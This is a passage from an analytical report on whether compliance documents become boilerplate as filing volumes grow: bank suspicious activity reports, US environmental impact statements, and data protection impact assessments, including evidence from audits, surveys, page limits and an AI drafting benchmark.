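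Figures on follow-up are scarce. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, studied more than 640,000 SARs from 2017 and found that about 4% led to any follow-up from law enforcement. Its members would like to file fewer reports, which gives them an interest in a low figure. The figure also probably leaves out investigators who read a report but never contacted the bank. Data from one year can't show whether the rate has fallen.

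More recently, 11.7% of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened in fiscal year 2025 began with a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind SARs and several other reports. About nine in ten of those filings were SARs. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, uses these figures for the comparison in its title. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the 28.7 million includes 21.5 million routine reports of large cash transactions, while the 275 covers one agency and only the cases that began with a SAR. On the same assumptions, about 308 cases began with a filing of any kind. Still, by Anthony's count, the share of investigations that begin with such a filing has fallen for four years in a row while the number of reports has risen, as one would expect if reports were losing value.

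Investigators complain about the volume. Teams in large districts download thousands of SARs a month, and an official quoted in Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* said, "If everything is important, then nothing is important." They cope by doing a kind of quick first sort. According to the IRS, review teams in 94 federal judicial districts meet regularly to pick out the reports worth pursuing and assign them to agencies. These teams seized assets worth $385.4 million between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, so the reports evidently still contain useful leads.

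*Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) compares the reports filed in 28 EU countries from 2006 to 2014 with convictions over the following years. At first, more reports seemed to go with more convictions, although a country with twice the reports had less than twice the convictions. But both numbers were rising over time across Europe. Once the researchers allowed for that trend, they found no significant link within countries, even though reports per head had risen by almost 240% on average.

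Jensen and colleagues found no clear effect on convictions in either direction, which is a problem for any government that measures success by the number of reports. The finding is weaker evidence for the crying wolf model, which predicts that convictions should eventually fall. Convictions are also rare, with a median of 0.34 a year per 100,000 people, so a modest effect would be hard to detect.

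Two Italian studies appear to disagree. In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) examined the years 2009 to 2012, just after Italy told banks to use their own judgement instead of fixed criteria. They concluded that banks were asking for less evidence before they reported, which probably meant more false alarms but fewer missed cases. They calculated their measure of how much evidence banks required from the number of reports, so part of its relationship with reporting may simply result from that calculation.

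*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) provides a better test of cause and effect, because it compares banks before and after inspections with banks that inspectors had not visited. Inspected banks went on to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This contradicts the idea that pressure on banks always produces low-quality reports. It is compatible with Takáts, who expected pressure to help until it becomes excessive, because Italian banks may not have reached that point.

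Some of the growth in SARs may reflect a rise in suspicious activity rather than defensive filing. Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2022) found that American banks under pressure to make profits adopt lax reporting policies, which attract criminal customers and so lead to more suspicious activity.

### Reports that nobody reads until later

Counting only the investigations that reports start may miss most of their use. Authorised users searched FinCEN's database 63.9 million times in fiscal year 2025. About 61.4 million of those searches came through federal agencies' own systems, and many were presumably automated, so the total is a poor measure of how often people read reports. Links between reports and cases are a better measure of use. In 88.6% of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal division opened that year, the main subject appeared in at least one filing. SARs or cash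 reports were linked to 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism.

Over-reporting does much less damage to database searches. In Takáts's model, the government knows only whether the bank reported a transaction, but an investigator who searches the database already has a name, so reports about other people do not get in the way. For example, banks must file a report for every cash transaction above $10,000, so the capture rate is 100% by design and the flag has an entropy of zero. The reports are still useful because their names, dates and amounts differ, and 66.8% of the tax investigations had a main subject who appeared in one.

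A link does not prove that the report helped, and people who handle a lot of cash will appear in the database whether or not they are criminals. Anthony objects that if reports are useful mainly after investigators have noticed a crime, investigators could get a warrant for the bank records instead. They would need to know which bank to ask, but FinCEN can help them find out. In 2025 it sent 1,065 requests on behalf of investigators, asking nearly 14,000 institutions whether they held accounts for particular suspects. These requests are limited to suspected terrorism and money laundering, so they could replace only some of the database searches.

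The defence works less well for risk assessments. A SAR records facts about a named person that may matter years later, but an environmental impact statement or a DPIA is supposed to improve a plan before it goes ahead. Someone who finds the warning in an archive afterwards can use it to assign blame but not to prevent the harm.

American regulators have started to weaken the incentives that Takáts described. In October 2025, FinCEN told banks that they do not have to document a decision not to file a SAR, and that regular manual reviews after filing one are optional, as PYMNTS reported. By contrast, the ICO's rule on documenting a decision against a DPIA adds a little work to that decision. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed that if a bank has properly established an anti-money-laundering programme, regulators should generally act against it only over its most serious failures. FinCEN acknowledges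 in the proposal that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July.

The proposal would reduce the expected penalty for an honest miss, much as Takáts recommended, but it includes no reporting fee and, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity, doesn't change the SAR requirements. Large penalties for wilful violations continue. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty ever for a broker-dealer, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Compliance officers who read about that fine may keep filing just in case, even if the new rules are more lenient about honest mistakes.

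All of these changes came after the fiscal year in which firms filed the 4.8 million reports. If Takáts is right and banks believe enforcement has softened, they should file fewer weak reports over the next few years, and a larger share of reports should lead to investigations.

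## What studies of environmental impact statements found

Since the 1970s, researchers have studied whether environmental impact statements (EISs) are specific and useful, and much of what they found is unfavorable. US agencies write few EISs, so these findings suggest that assessments can become boilerplate even when most cases don't require one.

### Fewer and longer

According to Paul Culhane's paper in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), 75 federal agencies wrote 10,475 impact statements in the first decade of NEPA, and some of the early ones had fewer than a dozen pages. Impact statements have since become much rarer and much longer. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) identified 761 actions for which an agency published a final statement in those six years and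 then made a formal decision. The Council obtained the documents for 656 of them. The median final statement had 447 pages. The mean was 661 because a few were very long, including four about a communications network for emergency services that averaged 5,654 pages each. These figures exclude appendices, which averaged another 1,042 pages.

Under the Council's regulations at the time, a final statement was normally supposed to be shorter than 150 pages, or 300 if the proposal was unusually complex. Only about 7% of the sample had 150 pages or fewer. That figure understates compliance, because the limit applied to the main analysis and not to the summary, the list of recipients or the replies to public comments. When the Council counted only the main text of statements from 2018, 19% had 150 pages or fewer and 51% had 300 or fewer.

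Some of the length has causes other than padding. The average statement grew by 86 pages between the draft and the final version, mostly because agencies added the comments they had received and their answers. Some statements also serve as management plans that another law requires. But the median statement was 365 pages at the Forest Service and 840 at the Bureau of Land Management, although both agencies mainly look after public land. The Council suggested that management and contracting practices might explain some of the variation between agencies, but did not test this.

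The two counts imply that agencies wrote about 1,000 statements a year in the 1970s and about 127 a year in the 2010s. The later figure leaves out statements that never led to a decision, but that can hardly account for an eightfold drop. *Reader-Friendly Environmental Documents* describes the Council's review of NEPA's first 25 years, which found clear evidence that the documents were getting longer each year. A passage it quotes says that statements often lacked "not raw data, but meaning", such as a plain comparison of what each option would do.

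If agencies padded statements because they had to write so many, the statements should have become shorter as the number fell. This comparison is imperfect because agencies now handle many smaller projects through lighter reviews, so the projects that still need a full statement are probably larger and more complicated than the average one in 1975.

### Grades for draft statements

For decades the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) graded other agencies' draft environmental impact statements. Under its *Environmental Impact Statement Rating System Criteria*, EPA gave each draft a letter for the environmental effects of the drafting agency's preferred option and a number for how adequate the information was. A draft could therefore get a good number even if the project it described was destructive, as long as it described the project thoroughly.

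Tzoumis and Finegold (2000), in *Looking at the quality of draft environmental impact statements over time*, tracked ratings on both scales from 1970 to 1997. Ratings fell over time, and top ratings became harder to get on either scale. Tzoumis continued the series to 2004 in *Comparing the quality of draft environmental impact statements by agencies* (2007) and found that performance remained weak, with drafts still containing insufficient and sometimes inadequate information. None of the four agencies that wrote the most statements consistently got the highest ratings, and some had periods of getting the lowest.

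Grades could have fallen because drafts got worse, graders got stricter or projects got harder to assess, and these studies did not have anyone regrade old drafts by a later standard. The scale may also have changed, since the environmental group NRDC dates the two-part grades to 1984, well after the series begins. The grades apply only to drafts, which agencies were supposed to improve in response to EPA's comments. So the ratings are weak evidence that final statements got worse. They are better evidence that added length did not improve quality, since EPA kept finding gaps in the information while the documents got longer.

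Nobody can extend the series to the present because EPA stopped giving grades and now sends only specific comments. NRDC criticised this change in *EPA Clouds Transparency for Environmental Impact Statements*.

### Checking predictions against outcomes

An environmental impact statement makes predictions, so it can be judged by comparing them with what happened. Culhane and a team of researchers did this for 29 projects, including dams, highways, nuclear facilities and housing developments. They started with a random sample of 150 statements filed between 1974 and 1978, then picked projects that had gone ahead, with similar numbers from each of five types. The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts. The team tried to find out what had happened for 239 of them, using agency records, official statistics and 120 interviews.

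The hard part was often working out what a statement had predicted. Fewer than a quarter of the 1,105 forecasts included numbers, and only one gave a numerical probability. A statement about new apartment buildings in St. Paul, Minnesota, forecast that the school system had "sufficient capacity" for the children who would live there. The local school had about 300 pupils at the time and had once had almost 600, so the forecast would have been right whether enrolment fell or almost doubled.

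The team gave each of the 239 forecasts one of 17 ratings, which fall into four groups:

| How the forecast compared with the outcome | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close, or arguably accurate | 69 | 29% |
| Not shown to be wrong, usually because it was vague | 85 | 36% |
| Wrong about the size of the effect, or doubtful in some other way | 65 | 27% |
| Contradicted by events, or a harmful effect missed or badly understated | 20 | 8% |

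Few forecasts failed outright, but some failed badly. An impact statement for a housing subdivision next to a police firing range in Virginia said there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983, a group of military police hit several houses and gardens with a few dozen stray bullets. Near Boston, the Army Corps of Engineers justified deepening a channel by predicting that larger tankers would use it. Visits by large ships fell instead, because the power station that received most of them closed around the time the work finished.

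Culhane deliberately used a double negative when he called the forecasts "not inaccurate". He also defended some of the vague ones. Anyone deciding whether to approve apartments in St. Paul needed to know that the schools had room, and a precise forecast of enrolment would have added little. But many vague forecasts can't be defended this way. A forecast that fits almost any outcome is of little use to a reader, even if it was written specially for the project, so vagueness can do the same damage as boilerplate.

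The ratings involved a lot of judgement. The team had adequate numerical data for only 53% of the 239 effects, and it gave the forecast the benefit of the doubt when the evidence was unclear. The statements also date from the 1970s, when impact statements were still new.

In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones examined 865 predictions for 28 British projects. They could check 488, and judged 79% of those accurate or nearly accurate, which is 44% of all 865. The 79% excludes the predictions they couldn't check, whereas Culhane included vague forecasts in his total. The two studies also used different standards for accuracy, so the higher British percentage doesn't show that British assessors were better at forecasting. In both countries, a large share of the predictions were impossible to verify.

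Studies like these are rare. Dipper (1998) reviewed the literature and found that checking predictions against actual outcomes was not widespread. Agencies that don't learn which forecasts were wrong have little chance of improving the next ones.

### Reused text

More recently, Scott, Marantz and Ulibarri (2022), in *Use of Boilerplate Language in Regulatory Documents*, used software to measure copying directly in 1,015 final impact statements that 22 agencies published between 2013 and 2020. The software looked for nearly matching passages in different documents or in different parts of one document. The researchers then tested whether the amount of reuse depended on the agency, the statement's authors, the project's type and location, and the involvement of consulting firms.

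Reuse occurred mostly where it had an obvious justification or where two statements shared authors or consultants. Scott and colleagues concluded that agencies "largely do not engage in pro forma compliance", or copying just to satisfy the formalities. This is the best large-scale evidence against the view that impact statements are boilerplate.

A consultant who copies a section from their last report may be reusing a sound description of the local geology, or may not have thought about the new project at all. Software would detect both as reuse between documents with a shared author, so someone has to read the copied passage to judge whether it belongs in the new report.

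A smaller study, *Recycled text and risk communication in natural gas pipeline environmental impact assessments* (Hileman, Angst and colleagues, 2021), comes closer to that. It looked at how the environmental reviews of 46 large American gas pipelines dealt with landslides. Scott was also an author. Each pipeline was at least 100 miles long and needed approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Most had a full impact statement, and eight had the shorter environmental assessment. Landslides are a real danger to pipelines, and a section of the Leach XPress pipeline in West Virginia exploded after one within six months of opening in 2018.

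The researchers compared the wording of each document's section on geological hazards with the miles of pipe that crossed ground at high risk of landslides. If writers had adapted the discussion to the danger, pipelines with very different risks should have had noticeably different text. But similarity in the text did not closely follow similarity in reported risk, and in many cases the writers had changed only the place names and figures.

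These sections are not pure boilerplate by the strict definition, because their figures differ. An engineer could compare the figures across projects and spot the dangerous pipeline. Hileman and colleagues were worried about other readers, such as a landowner who reads that a pipeline crosses 40 miles of unstable ground but cannot tell whether that is a lot, because the surrounding text has the same calm tone it would have for two miles. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test it on readers.

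The results are compatible. The larger study shows where agencies across government reuse text, and the pipeline study shows that reusing text can hide an important difference even when there is a sensible explanation for the reuse. Hileman and colleagues also pointed out that standard wording has advantages, because lawyers may already have checked it and a team of specialists can organise its work around it.

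Too little standardisation is also a problem. Carrasco, Blank and Sills (2006), in *Characterizing environmental impact statements for road projects in North Carolina, USA*, compared 20 years of statements on the state's roads and found that they varied widely in which facts they reported and how they defined an impact. Zapatka and Landau (2026) had the same difficulty. Agencies discuss a project's effect on the view under headings as different as "Visual Resources", "Aesthetics" and "Viewshed", so matching sections are hard to find even with a computer.

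Nobody seems to have published a similar search for reused text in the collection of NEPA documents behind Zapatka and Landau's figures. It would be worth doing because the collection also includes the lighter reviews, which some offices write in far larger numbers. A researcher could check whether an office's text becomes more repetitive as its output grows, which is much closer to the question of what happens when almost everything meets a threshold.

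### Why an agency would pad

In *Toward a smarter NEPA*, the law professor Bradley Karkkainen (2002) argued that agencies substitute quantity for quality to protect themselves against lawsuits over a statement's adequacy, and often produce large, costly and uninformative documents. Predictions about the environment are inexact, so an opponent can always dispute them. An agency can't make a forecast about fish populations in 2040 certain, for example, but it can make sure that nobody accuses it of leaving something out. This explanation doesn't depend on how many statements agencies write.

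Tsuda, in *Administrative Bulkheads*, quotes Karkkainen's description of the incentive to "overstuff" a statement "with information from every available source, regardless of its quality".

Suppose covering one more topic costs an agency $50,000, and losing in court would cost it $20 million in delays and repeated work (both figures are invented). Covering the topic is worthwhile for the agency if it lowers the chance of losing by more than 0.25 percentage points. Almost any topic an opponent might raise would meet that threshold. The calculation leaves out the time people must spend reading the extra pages, because the agency doesn't pay for it.

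Nobody has measured how much of the statements' length comes from fear of lawsuits. The Council on Environmental Quality listed possible legal challenges among the factors that may affect length, but did not estimate their effect. In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, Ruple and Race found that opponents took only one in 450 NEPA decisions to court. That makes the fear look exaggerated, although most NEPA decisions are minor and the rate for impact statements is presumably higher. They also found that agencies were less likely to face a challenge over statements they had spent longer preparing. Padding may help prevent challenges, but so may careful analysis, which also takes time.

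Culhane's results support one part of the account. Forecasts about controversial effects, the ones most likely to end up in court, were the least accurate of any group he examined. They averaged 2.29 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.80 for all 239 forecasts. If agencies' forecasts are least reliable on the subjects opponents care about most, agencies have good reason to look for protection other than accuracy.

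Karkkainen's explanation of boilerplate applies whatever share of actions meets the threshold. Agencies use exclusions for the great majority of actions, and people still complain that impact statements are padded, so a threshold that captures almost everything can't be the only cause of boilerplate. Such a threshold could still make boilerplate worse, and evidence about impact statements can't rule that out.

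It is also unlikely that agencies padded these documents because they had too many to write. The Forest Service produced more than any other agency in the Council's sample, but its 161 statements over six years come to only about 27 a year for an organisation that manages land across the whole country. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission produced 17 in all. Readers, however, face about 216,000 pages a year, based on 127 statements of average length, including appendices. A few very long documents can use up as much review capacity as many short ones, so a regulator who raised a threshold to relieve reviewers might lose the benefit if the remaining assessments grew longer.

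Karkkainen wanted agencies to rely less on prediction and more on measuring what happens after a project goes ahead, so they could correct mistakes as they appeared. NEPA does not require such monitoring. Congress addressed the length of the documents more directly.

### The page limits of 2023

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of June 2023 wrote into law the limits of 75 pages for assessments and 150 for impact statements. It allows 300 pages for a statement on an extraordinarily complex proposal. Appendices don't count toward these limits. Until 2025, federal rules also defined a page as 500 words, not counting citations, maps, graphs and tables.

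Zapatka and Landau applied that definition to energy projects and compared documents from before and after the Act. The mean length of an impact statement fell from 317 pages to 269, and the median from 260 to 212. These figures are much lower than the Council's 661 and 447 largely because the two studies counted pages differently, so the difference is not evidence of a long decline. Environmental assessments hardly changed in length, probably because most were already short enough.

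After the Act, 83% of environmental assessments for energy projects were within the 75-page limit. The limit for impact statements was 150 pages, or 300 if the proposal was extraordinarily complex. Of these statements, 32% had no more than 150 pages, 33% had between 150 and 300, and 35% had more than 300.

Zapatka and Landau describe the reduction as real but modest, and warn that the Act may not have caused it. They sorted reviews by decision date. An impact statement takes years, so many in the "after" group must have been far along when Congress passed the limits. Statements that agencies began after that will provide a better test.

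They measured neither quality nor appendices, which leaves open the more important question of whether an agency that has to cut 100 pages removes padding, removes analysis, or moves either one to an appendix. Moving material would be easy, since appendices averaged over 1,000 pages even before the limits existed. If Karkkainen is right, we should expect agencies to do this, because a page limit does not reduce their fear of leaving out something they might need on file in a lawsuit.

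The permitting law of December 2026 directly targets agencies' fear of lawsuits by weakening the remedies challengers can win in court. Karkkainen's account and Bookbinder's warning that agencies will put minimal effort into reviews both imply that agencies will respond by writing shorter statements. Researchers will therefore have to read the statements, rather than count their pages, to determine which of them was right.

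### Whether statements improved projects

A padded, vague impact statement can still do some good if writing it makes an agency change its plans. Aagaard (2012), in *A Functional Approach to Risks and Uncertainties Under NEPA*, wrote that NEPA generates "too much rote discussion and not enough penetrating analysis", but also that most studies had found a "moderately positive effect" on how much agencies consider the environment in their decisions. Many of these agencies exist to build roads or license power plants, and had not traditionally regarded the environment as their concern.

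The audit of 29 projects included 35 promises to limit damage, and agencies mostly kept them. For example, the Army Corps promised to limit vibration from blasting rock near petroleum tanks in the port of Boston to 0.5 inches per second at the nearest building on shore. A contractor measured every blast over 36 days. Only three readings were above 0.23, and the highest, 0.53, was about the same as when a small child jumped on a carpeted floor in the house where the contractor was taking measurements. These promises were more accurate than any other kind of forecast in the study, perhaps because an agency has far more control over its own conduct than over fish or tanker traffic. But a kept promise shows that the statement improved the project only if the agency would not have taken the same precaution anyway, and a careful engineer might have limited blasting beside petroleum tanks even if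 NEPA had not required a statement.

Newer research by Stava and colleagues, cited in *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025), found that public participation had a statistically significant role in shaping decisions under NEPA. If so, some of the benefit comes from the process around the document and would remain even if the document were badly written.

Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), however, wrote in *How Does Stakeholder Involvement Affect Environmental Impact Assessment?* that there is "scant evidence" of the environmental, social or economic impacts of such assessments. This contradicts Aagaard less than it seems to, because he was summarising studies of how agencies make decisions, while they were asking about effects on the world. An agency can take the environment more seriously without anyone being able to show that a river is cleaner, especially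 if nobody measures the river afterwards. Fair comparisons are also difficult to find, because projects with an impact statement are usually larger and more harmful than projects without one.

Karkkainen argued that agencies also reduce a project's harm beforehand to avoid the cost of an impact statement. These improvements happen in projects that never have a statement.

### Drafting with AI

AI could considerably lower the cost of writing these documents. *DraftNEPABench* tested how well it can draft sections of an impact statement. The study was by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues at OpenAI and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the government laboratory that assembled the NEPA collection. Nineteen specialists experienced in writing impact statements prepared 102 tasks from 22 published statements. Each task specified what the section should contain and which source documents to use.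 The published sections averaged 1,266 words and drew on six sources.

The researchers compared two ways of using AI. In the simpler one, software picked out relevant passages from the sources and a language model wrote the section from them. In the other, the model worked as an agent that planned the task, opened the documents itself, wrote a draft and checked whether it was complete. Three language models graded each draft from 1 to 5, using the published section as a guide and criteria that the specialists had written. Specialists also graded drafts to check the models' grades.

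Agents did better than the simpler method, though Acharya and colleagues saw room for improvement. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, and current models are much stronger. According to Gend's *DraftNEPABench*, a consultancy's summary of the announcement in February 2026, specialists estimated that such agents could save one to five hours on each subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time. This saving would be useful but modest, and drafting is only part of a process that also includes fieldwork, consultation and negotiation between agencies.

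The test is a poor measure of padding because its criteria cover only structure, clarity, accuracy and references. A section could score well on all four and still not help someone choose between two pipeline routes. The published sections also serve as the model answers, so an AI that closely imitates a padded or vague one will get a good grade. The specialists had also already chosen the sources, which is a large part of an author's job.

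Cheaper drafting could make overstuffing worse. In the invented example, an agency added a topic if doing so lowered its chance of losing in court by more than 0.25 percentage points. If AI cut the cost of covering a topic from $50,000 to $5,000, the agency would add it for a reduction of more than 0.025 points. The page limits would keep most of the new material out of the main text, but not out of the appendices. Takáts similarly argued that banks report more when reports become cheaper to produce.

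Opponents have the same tools. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* notes that agencies are receiving more public comments and that people now use generative AI to write them. Agencies and their contractors are developing AI tools to sort the comments. An agency that expects opponents to search its statement for omissions with AI has even more reason to include everything. But the same kind of software could help an official find the three pages that matter in a thousand-page appendix.

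## What data protection impact assessments contain

Agencies publish environmental impact statements, so researchers can study them in bulk. Most organisations keep their DPIAs private, so outsiders know much less about what is in them. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on how organisations use privacy impact assessments, an older and broader family of documents that includes DPIAs. The review found 45 relevant studies among 746 search results. Only four were quantitative. Another 28 were qualitative, and the reviewers found weaknesses in their methods.

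The best evidence on the text of DPIAs comes from a regulator that can ask to see them.

### DPIAs from the EU's own institutions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions, from the Commission to small specialist agencies, handle personal data. These institutions follow a separate regulation whose rule on DPIAs is nearly the same as the GDPR's.

In its first survey, the EDPS (2020) received replies from 40 institutions and the full text of 17 finished DPIAs. They ranged from five to 55 pages, averaging just over 16. The EDPS doubted that anyone could write a meaningful DPIA in five pages, but it also called length a weak indicator, since some institutions wrote prose and others filled spreadsheets in small print. It was more concerned that some DPIAs dealt with risks to the institution instead of risks to the people whose data it processes, which a DPIA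 is supposed to cover. One data protection officer reported that colleagues toned down the risks or chose whatever safeguards were convenient, and did not document those decisions.

The EDPS acknowledged that seventeen documents are too few to support general conclusions. It repeated the exercise on a larger scale four years later, and *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) presents the preliminary results. The EDPS asked 72 institutions for their two latest DPIAs, except the Commission, the Parliament and the Council's secretariat, which it asked for ten each. It requested only DPIAs on which the institution had decided not to consult the EDPS. It received 79 documents out of a possible 168.

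| What the EDPS looked for | DPIAs without it | Share of the 79 |
|---|---|---|
| An adequate assessment of risks to people's rights and freedoms | 37 | 47% |
| The legal minimum on necessity and proportionality | 15 | 19% |
| A record of the data protection officer's input | 34 | 43% |
| A record of consulting representatives of the people affected | 76 | 96% |

García Sánchez also reported "lots of box-ticking". Many DPIAs gave each risk a numerical score without explaining it. Some left out risks that the same institution had identified during screening, and one referred to "possible measures" without naming any. The sections on necessity and proportionality most often went wrong by explaining why the institution needed the data without addressing whether the benefit justified the intrusion.

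This is the largest review of DPIA texts described here, but it did not compare the wording of different documents, so it did not measure boilerplate directly. The slides give no definition of box-ticking and no count of the DPIAs affected by it. The figure of 37 inadequate risk assessments is firmer, although an assessment can fall short of the legal standard and still be specific to its case. For example, a detailed analysis of how hackers might break into a database would fail if it ignored what the institution itself planned to do with the data.

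### Two ways to describe the same risk

Several of the institutions in the 2020 survey had security cameras outside buildings on the routes of political demonstrations. These cameras may discourage people from demonstrating, a danger named in the EDPS's guidelines on video surveillance. Almost none of the DPIAs mentioned this danger, though some mentioned demonstrators as a possible threat to the building.

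The table shows two ways to fill in a DPIA for such a camera. The wording is invented, but the left column has faults that the EDPS described, and the right column follows its advice to start from the people being filmed.

| Part of the DPIA | Boilerplate | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The cameras may affect the privacy of individuals. | People may stay away from marches past the entrance because the cameras could identify them. |
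| People affected | Data subjects | Marchers and passers-by, who cannot avoid the street |
| Rating | Likelihood 2, severity 2: low | Likely on the dozen days a year with a march, and severe for anyone whose employer or home government learns of their politics |
| Safeguard | Appropriate technical and organisational measures | Software blurs the pavement, and guards must log a reason before they remove the blur. |
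| Follow-up | Regular review | The security manager checks the log after every march. |

The wording in the left column could equally describe a supermarket car park, and nobody can show that "appropriate measures" is wrong. The right column is specific enough to check. If there are 40 marches a year instead of a dozen, or the guards remove the blur every time, a reader can point that out. The specific wording isn't much longer, so a short DPIA can still be a good one.

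The EDPS found that some DPIAs described risks specifically. A network that planned to use health data in its communications considered that its patients had rare diseases and that the publicity could harm their professional reputations for years. Another institution included a question in its template about whether the processing might deter people from exercising their fundamental rights. It gave the example of investigators reading the content of staff emails, not just the record of who wrote to whom, which would discourage free expression.

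Some repeated text is harmless. The UK's ICO has disclosed its own DPIA for a survey about fertility and period-tracking apps. The survey ran on the ICO's website, so the entry on outside companies that might handle the data refers readers to the website's privacy notice and excludes those existing services from the assessment. The same words would fit any survey on that website, which makes them boilerplate by a strict definition. But they save the writer from describing the website again and leave more time for the unusual part, that people may be answering questions about their fertility.

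Freedom-of-information requests can uncover more DPIAs like this one, including those of police forces and health services. But people usually request documents about projects that already worry them, so a collection built this way would not be representative of all DPIAs.

### How organisations produce them

*Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey covering private companies as well as public bodies. In March 2025 the researchers used email, LinkedIn and professional networks to find people who had worked on DPIAs, and received 29 usable responses. About 62% of respondents worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

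Ninety percent of respondents used text templates. To identify risks, 31% consulted other DPIAs, and 41% did so to choose safeguards. This can carry over incomplete reasoning, but it can also give writers good ideas they would otherwise have missed. When respondents picked up to three main difficulties, 79% chose the complexity of the processing, 59% chose lack of time, and only 14% chose unclear legal requirements.

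More than half of the respondents rated their organisation's DPIAs as good or very good, and only one called them poor. The EDPS was much more critical of the DPIAs it read. These were not the same DPIAs, and Hansen and colleagues suspect that their respondents are more involved in data protection than the average employee. Even so, people who write DPIAs probably judge them generously, so their ratings are a poor substitute for reading the documents.

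Respondents also estimated how many of the processes they screened went on to a full DPIA. Thirteen said about a quarter, seven said half, seven said three quarters and two said all. These answers average 48%, which is a rough estimate of how often processing of all kinds meets the DPIA threshold. The estimate relies on memory and round numbers, and it gives an organisation with five processes the same weight as one with 500. It is consistent with the ICO's view that the vast majority of AI processing meets the threshold, because AI is only part of what these organisations screen.

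### Whether volume explains the box-ticking

If a near-universal threshold were the main cause of box-ticking, box-ticking should be rare in organisations that write very few DPIAs, such as EU institutions. The 72 institutions in the 2024 survey had completed 242 since 2018, an average of 3.4 each in about six years. Forty-one had done one or none, and only three more than 20.

García Sánchez did not report the faults separately for busy and inexperienced institutions. But because of how the EDPS chose its sample, the three busiest institutions could have supplied at most ten DPIAs each, or 30 of the 79. Even if all 30 assessed people's rights inadequately, at least seven of the 37 DPIAs with that fault came from institutions that had written 20 or fewer in six years. The true number is probably much higher, because there is no evidence that only the busiest institutions wrote inadequate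 ones.

Their threshold was not near-universal either. In 2020 one institution said all its processing operations had met at most one of the nine criteria, and another said none had come "even close" to requiring a DPIA. Box-ticking can therefore develop without a near-universal threshold, as padding did in impact statements. The surveys can't show whether box-ticking gets worse when more operations meet the threshold, because they did not compare similar institutions with different workloads.

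The number of DPIAs is also an incomplete measure of workload. Some data protection officers in the 2020 survey did the job part-time, and one was also the agency's legal officer. A single DPIA can overload an officer with so little time. When that happens, the problem is a shortage of staff time, and raising the threshold would help less than giving the officer another day a week.

Lack of practice is a plausible alternative explanation. One officer wanted the EDPS to publish a model DPIA with the answers filled in, so that other institutions could "replicate the details". That is close to asking for boilerplate, and the request came from people who did not know what a good answer looked like. Another officer suggested doing some DPIAs that the law did not require, to help staff learn. If inexperience is the cause, a lower threshold could improve quality by giving writers more practice.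 But practice alone is evidently not enough, because the EDPS still found box-ticking in 2024, after institutions had gained some experience, and Hansen and colleagues' mostly experienced respondents still struggled with complexity.

The evidence about templates is more direct, because García Sánchez traced particular faults to particular forms. Some forms had no place to enter risks that the institution had found during screening, so those risks were left out of the DPIA. Others followed the methods of information security, which made it hard to record any harm that did not involve a leak or an attack. The best results came from forms with full instructions, examples and counterexamples, especially if writers had to give a reason for each box they ticked. Careful institutions may also choose better forms, so the forms may not fully explain the better results.

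Ticking boxes without giving reasons can also keep a case below the threshold for a DPIA. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, one institution screened a plan to record the health of its staff and the symptoms of people they lived with. It ticked the criterion for sensitive data and answered "NO" to automated decisions, vulnerable people and the denial of a right or service. Because only one criterion was met, it did not carry out a DPIA. The EDPS pointed out that symptoms might automatically bar someone from the office, and that the households might include children, who can count as vulnerable. The decision may have been right, but the form did not require reasons, so nobody could tell how the institution had reached it.

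Writers may also take less care if they expect nobody to read the result. Only eight of the 72 institutions had a policy of publishing DPIAs, and in Hansen and colleagues' survey 7% of respondents said their organisation made the results public. Some institutions explained in 2020 that publication might reveal security weaknesses, which is a fair reason to withhold a few pages but not a whole document. The EDPS expected few institutions to consult it about their DPIAs, and even fewer did. One data protection officer wrote that controllers saw DPIAs as unnecessary bureaucracy, partly because not every DPIA had to go to the EDPS. This supports the idea that writers take less care when they expect no readers, but it is one person's account. The 2024 sample can't test the idea, because the EDPS deliberately collected DPIAs on which nobody had consulted it.

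Authorities sometimes read DPIAs afterwards. FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low in one assessment and still received a fine under Article 35 (Rijo, 2026, *DPIA*). A company can easily give itself a low score, but that score offers little protection if a regulator later examines the reasoning.

### The European Data Protection Board's template

In 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities and succeeded the Article 29 Working Party, proposed a common form. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) starts with a description of the processing, then covers its legal basis, safeguards, necessity, proportionality and risks, and ends with a final decision. It has tick boxes for the nine criteria and for facts such as the type of data. Most matters of judgement also have a space for an explanation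 beside the box.

Several parts of the template correspond closely to the faults that the EDPS found. Proportionality has its own section, so a writer who considers only necessity leaves a visible gap. The template also has separate sections for harm from processing that works as planned, such as the camera's effect on demonstrators, and harm from accidents and attacks, such as a stolen recording. Under necessity, the writer has to give evidence that the plan is the least intrusive option, for example by describing the alternatives.

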